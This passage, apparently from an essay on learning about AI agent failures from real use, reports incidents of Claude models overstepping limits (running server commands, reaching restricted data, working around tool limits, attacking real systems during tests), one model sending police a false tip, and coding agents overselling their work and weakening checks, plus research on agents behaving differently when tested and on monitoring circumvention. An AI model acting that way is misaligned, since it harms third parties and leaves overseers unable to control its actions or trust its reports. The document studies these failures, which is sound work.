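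Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported similar behaviour that October. Claude had run commands on a server, reached restricted data, submitted a sensitive form and worked around limits on one of its tools. Some of the websites involved belonged to American government agencies. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that one model sent a police department a tip about a homicide, claiming to remember seeing someone who matched the description. Anthropic said the cases had minimal real-world impact, and it notified the agencies.

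Anthropic found these problems in a review that began in July. It also said that its alignment training was not yet sufficient for skills such as search and computer use, according to the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026). This is close to a direct answer from a developer on whether its existing training covers agents.

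### Length, damage and detection

A chatbot without tools can do harm only through the person who reads its reply, and that person may ignore a bad reply or complain about it. An agent can act directly, and it may work for hours or days without anybody reading each step. OpenAI found that every step could look acceptable even when the overall result was not.

Some errors are easier to undo than others. OpenAI could withdraw the flattering GPT-4o update within days, but it could not undo what people had already done on the model's advice. A programmer can usually restore an earlier version of some code, but OpenAI could not take back a published method from its competitors. An agent with broad permissions fits poorly with Christiano's sense of low stakes, because one action can do lasting damage long before retraining.

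Users quickly noticed GPT-4o's flattery, but they can miss subtler faults, such as encouragement of a false belief. Agents' errors can also be very hard to find. During cybersecurity tests in 2026, several Claude models attacked real systems because a mistake had left the tests connected to the internet. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) describes a review of more than 141,000 records. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that a wider search of about 481 million transcripts identified four incidents. Most of those transcripts had nothing to do with cyberattacks, so the numbers don't give a meaningful error rate, but they show how much searching a company may have to do.

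These incidents also have something in common with role-play, because Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, much as a user might tell a chatbot that a conversation is fiction. When researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the setting was real, Claude Mythos 5 still attacked, although it acknowledged a greater chance of real harm. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has instructed Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

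### Coding products as a testing ground

Coding products are closer than chatbots to the agents developers need to learn about, and they already have many users. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) used an AI judge to examine about 8,600 real coding sessions from a public dataset and from Transluce, the research organisation that ran the study. Zhang looked for agents that oversold their success, for example by calling incomplete work finished, and for agents that weakened checks on their work without permission.

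| | Public dataset | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Severe overselling | 1.8% of 4,788 | 0.1% of 3,627 |
| Severe weakening of checks | 1.9% of 4,990 | 0.0% of 3,671 |

Overselling is the agent failure that most resembles flattery. Williams and colleagues' chatbot learned to give false booking confirmations, and models trained for warmth made mistakes. These findings make it plausible that rewarding approval in chat could lead agents to give false reports. Zhang's figures can't confirm this, because an agent might also learn to exaggerate from rewards for completing tasks.

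The public sessions were far more informative than Transluce's own, which contained almost no severe misconduct. The two groups may have used different models and done different work, but the contrast suggests that a company shouldn't rely only on its own staff. Staff can report problems and stop an experiment quickly, but outside customers bring more varied tasks.

Data from real use can also be used to check artificial tests. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in agent safety tests and in similar situations from real use at OpenAI. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose substantially improved its performance when the explanation was correct and substantially worsened it when the explanation was wrong. Tests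 can therefore exaggerate a danger as well as miss one. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* gives models' awareness of tests as one reason to build tests from production conversations, and the same reasoning applies to building them from records of agents at work.

Developers already watch this kind of use. Anthropic's risk report covering Claude Opus 4.6 lists automatic monitoring of how its staff use Claude Code, its coding agent. For a later model, Mythos Preview, *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's findings, says that monitoring found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions, the separate pieces of output that make up a session. That looks tiny beside Zhang's 1.9% of sessions, but the units differ. If one completion in 10,000 contained such an attempt, and a session had 200 independent completions, the chance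 of at least one attempt in a session would be

1 − 0.9999^200 ≈ 2%.

Internal use and coding products now teach companies more about agents than consumer chat does, because they involve the tools, permissions and long tasks that cause problems. Consumer chat is still better for studying how models respond to emotional users. The models Lu and colleagues tested kept to their usual character when they helped with code, so a company that watched only its coding product would probably see little of the drift that appeared in therapy-like conversations. It would also learn little about attachment, loneliness or how models respond to someone in crisis.

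Both kinds of evidence will matter if agents start handling people's private lives. The people who regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted chose to send them, but an agent with access to the user's phone could send such messages itself. A developer could test whether emotional conversation makes that riskier by giving a model the same simulated messaging task after an hour of technical questions and after an hour with a distressed user, then comparing what it sends.
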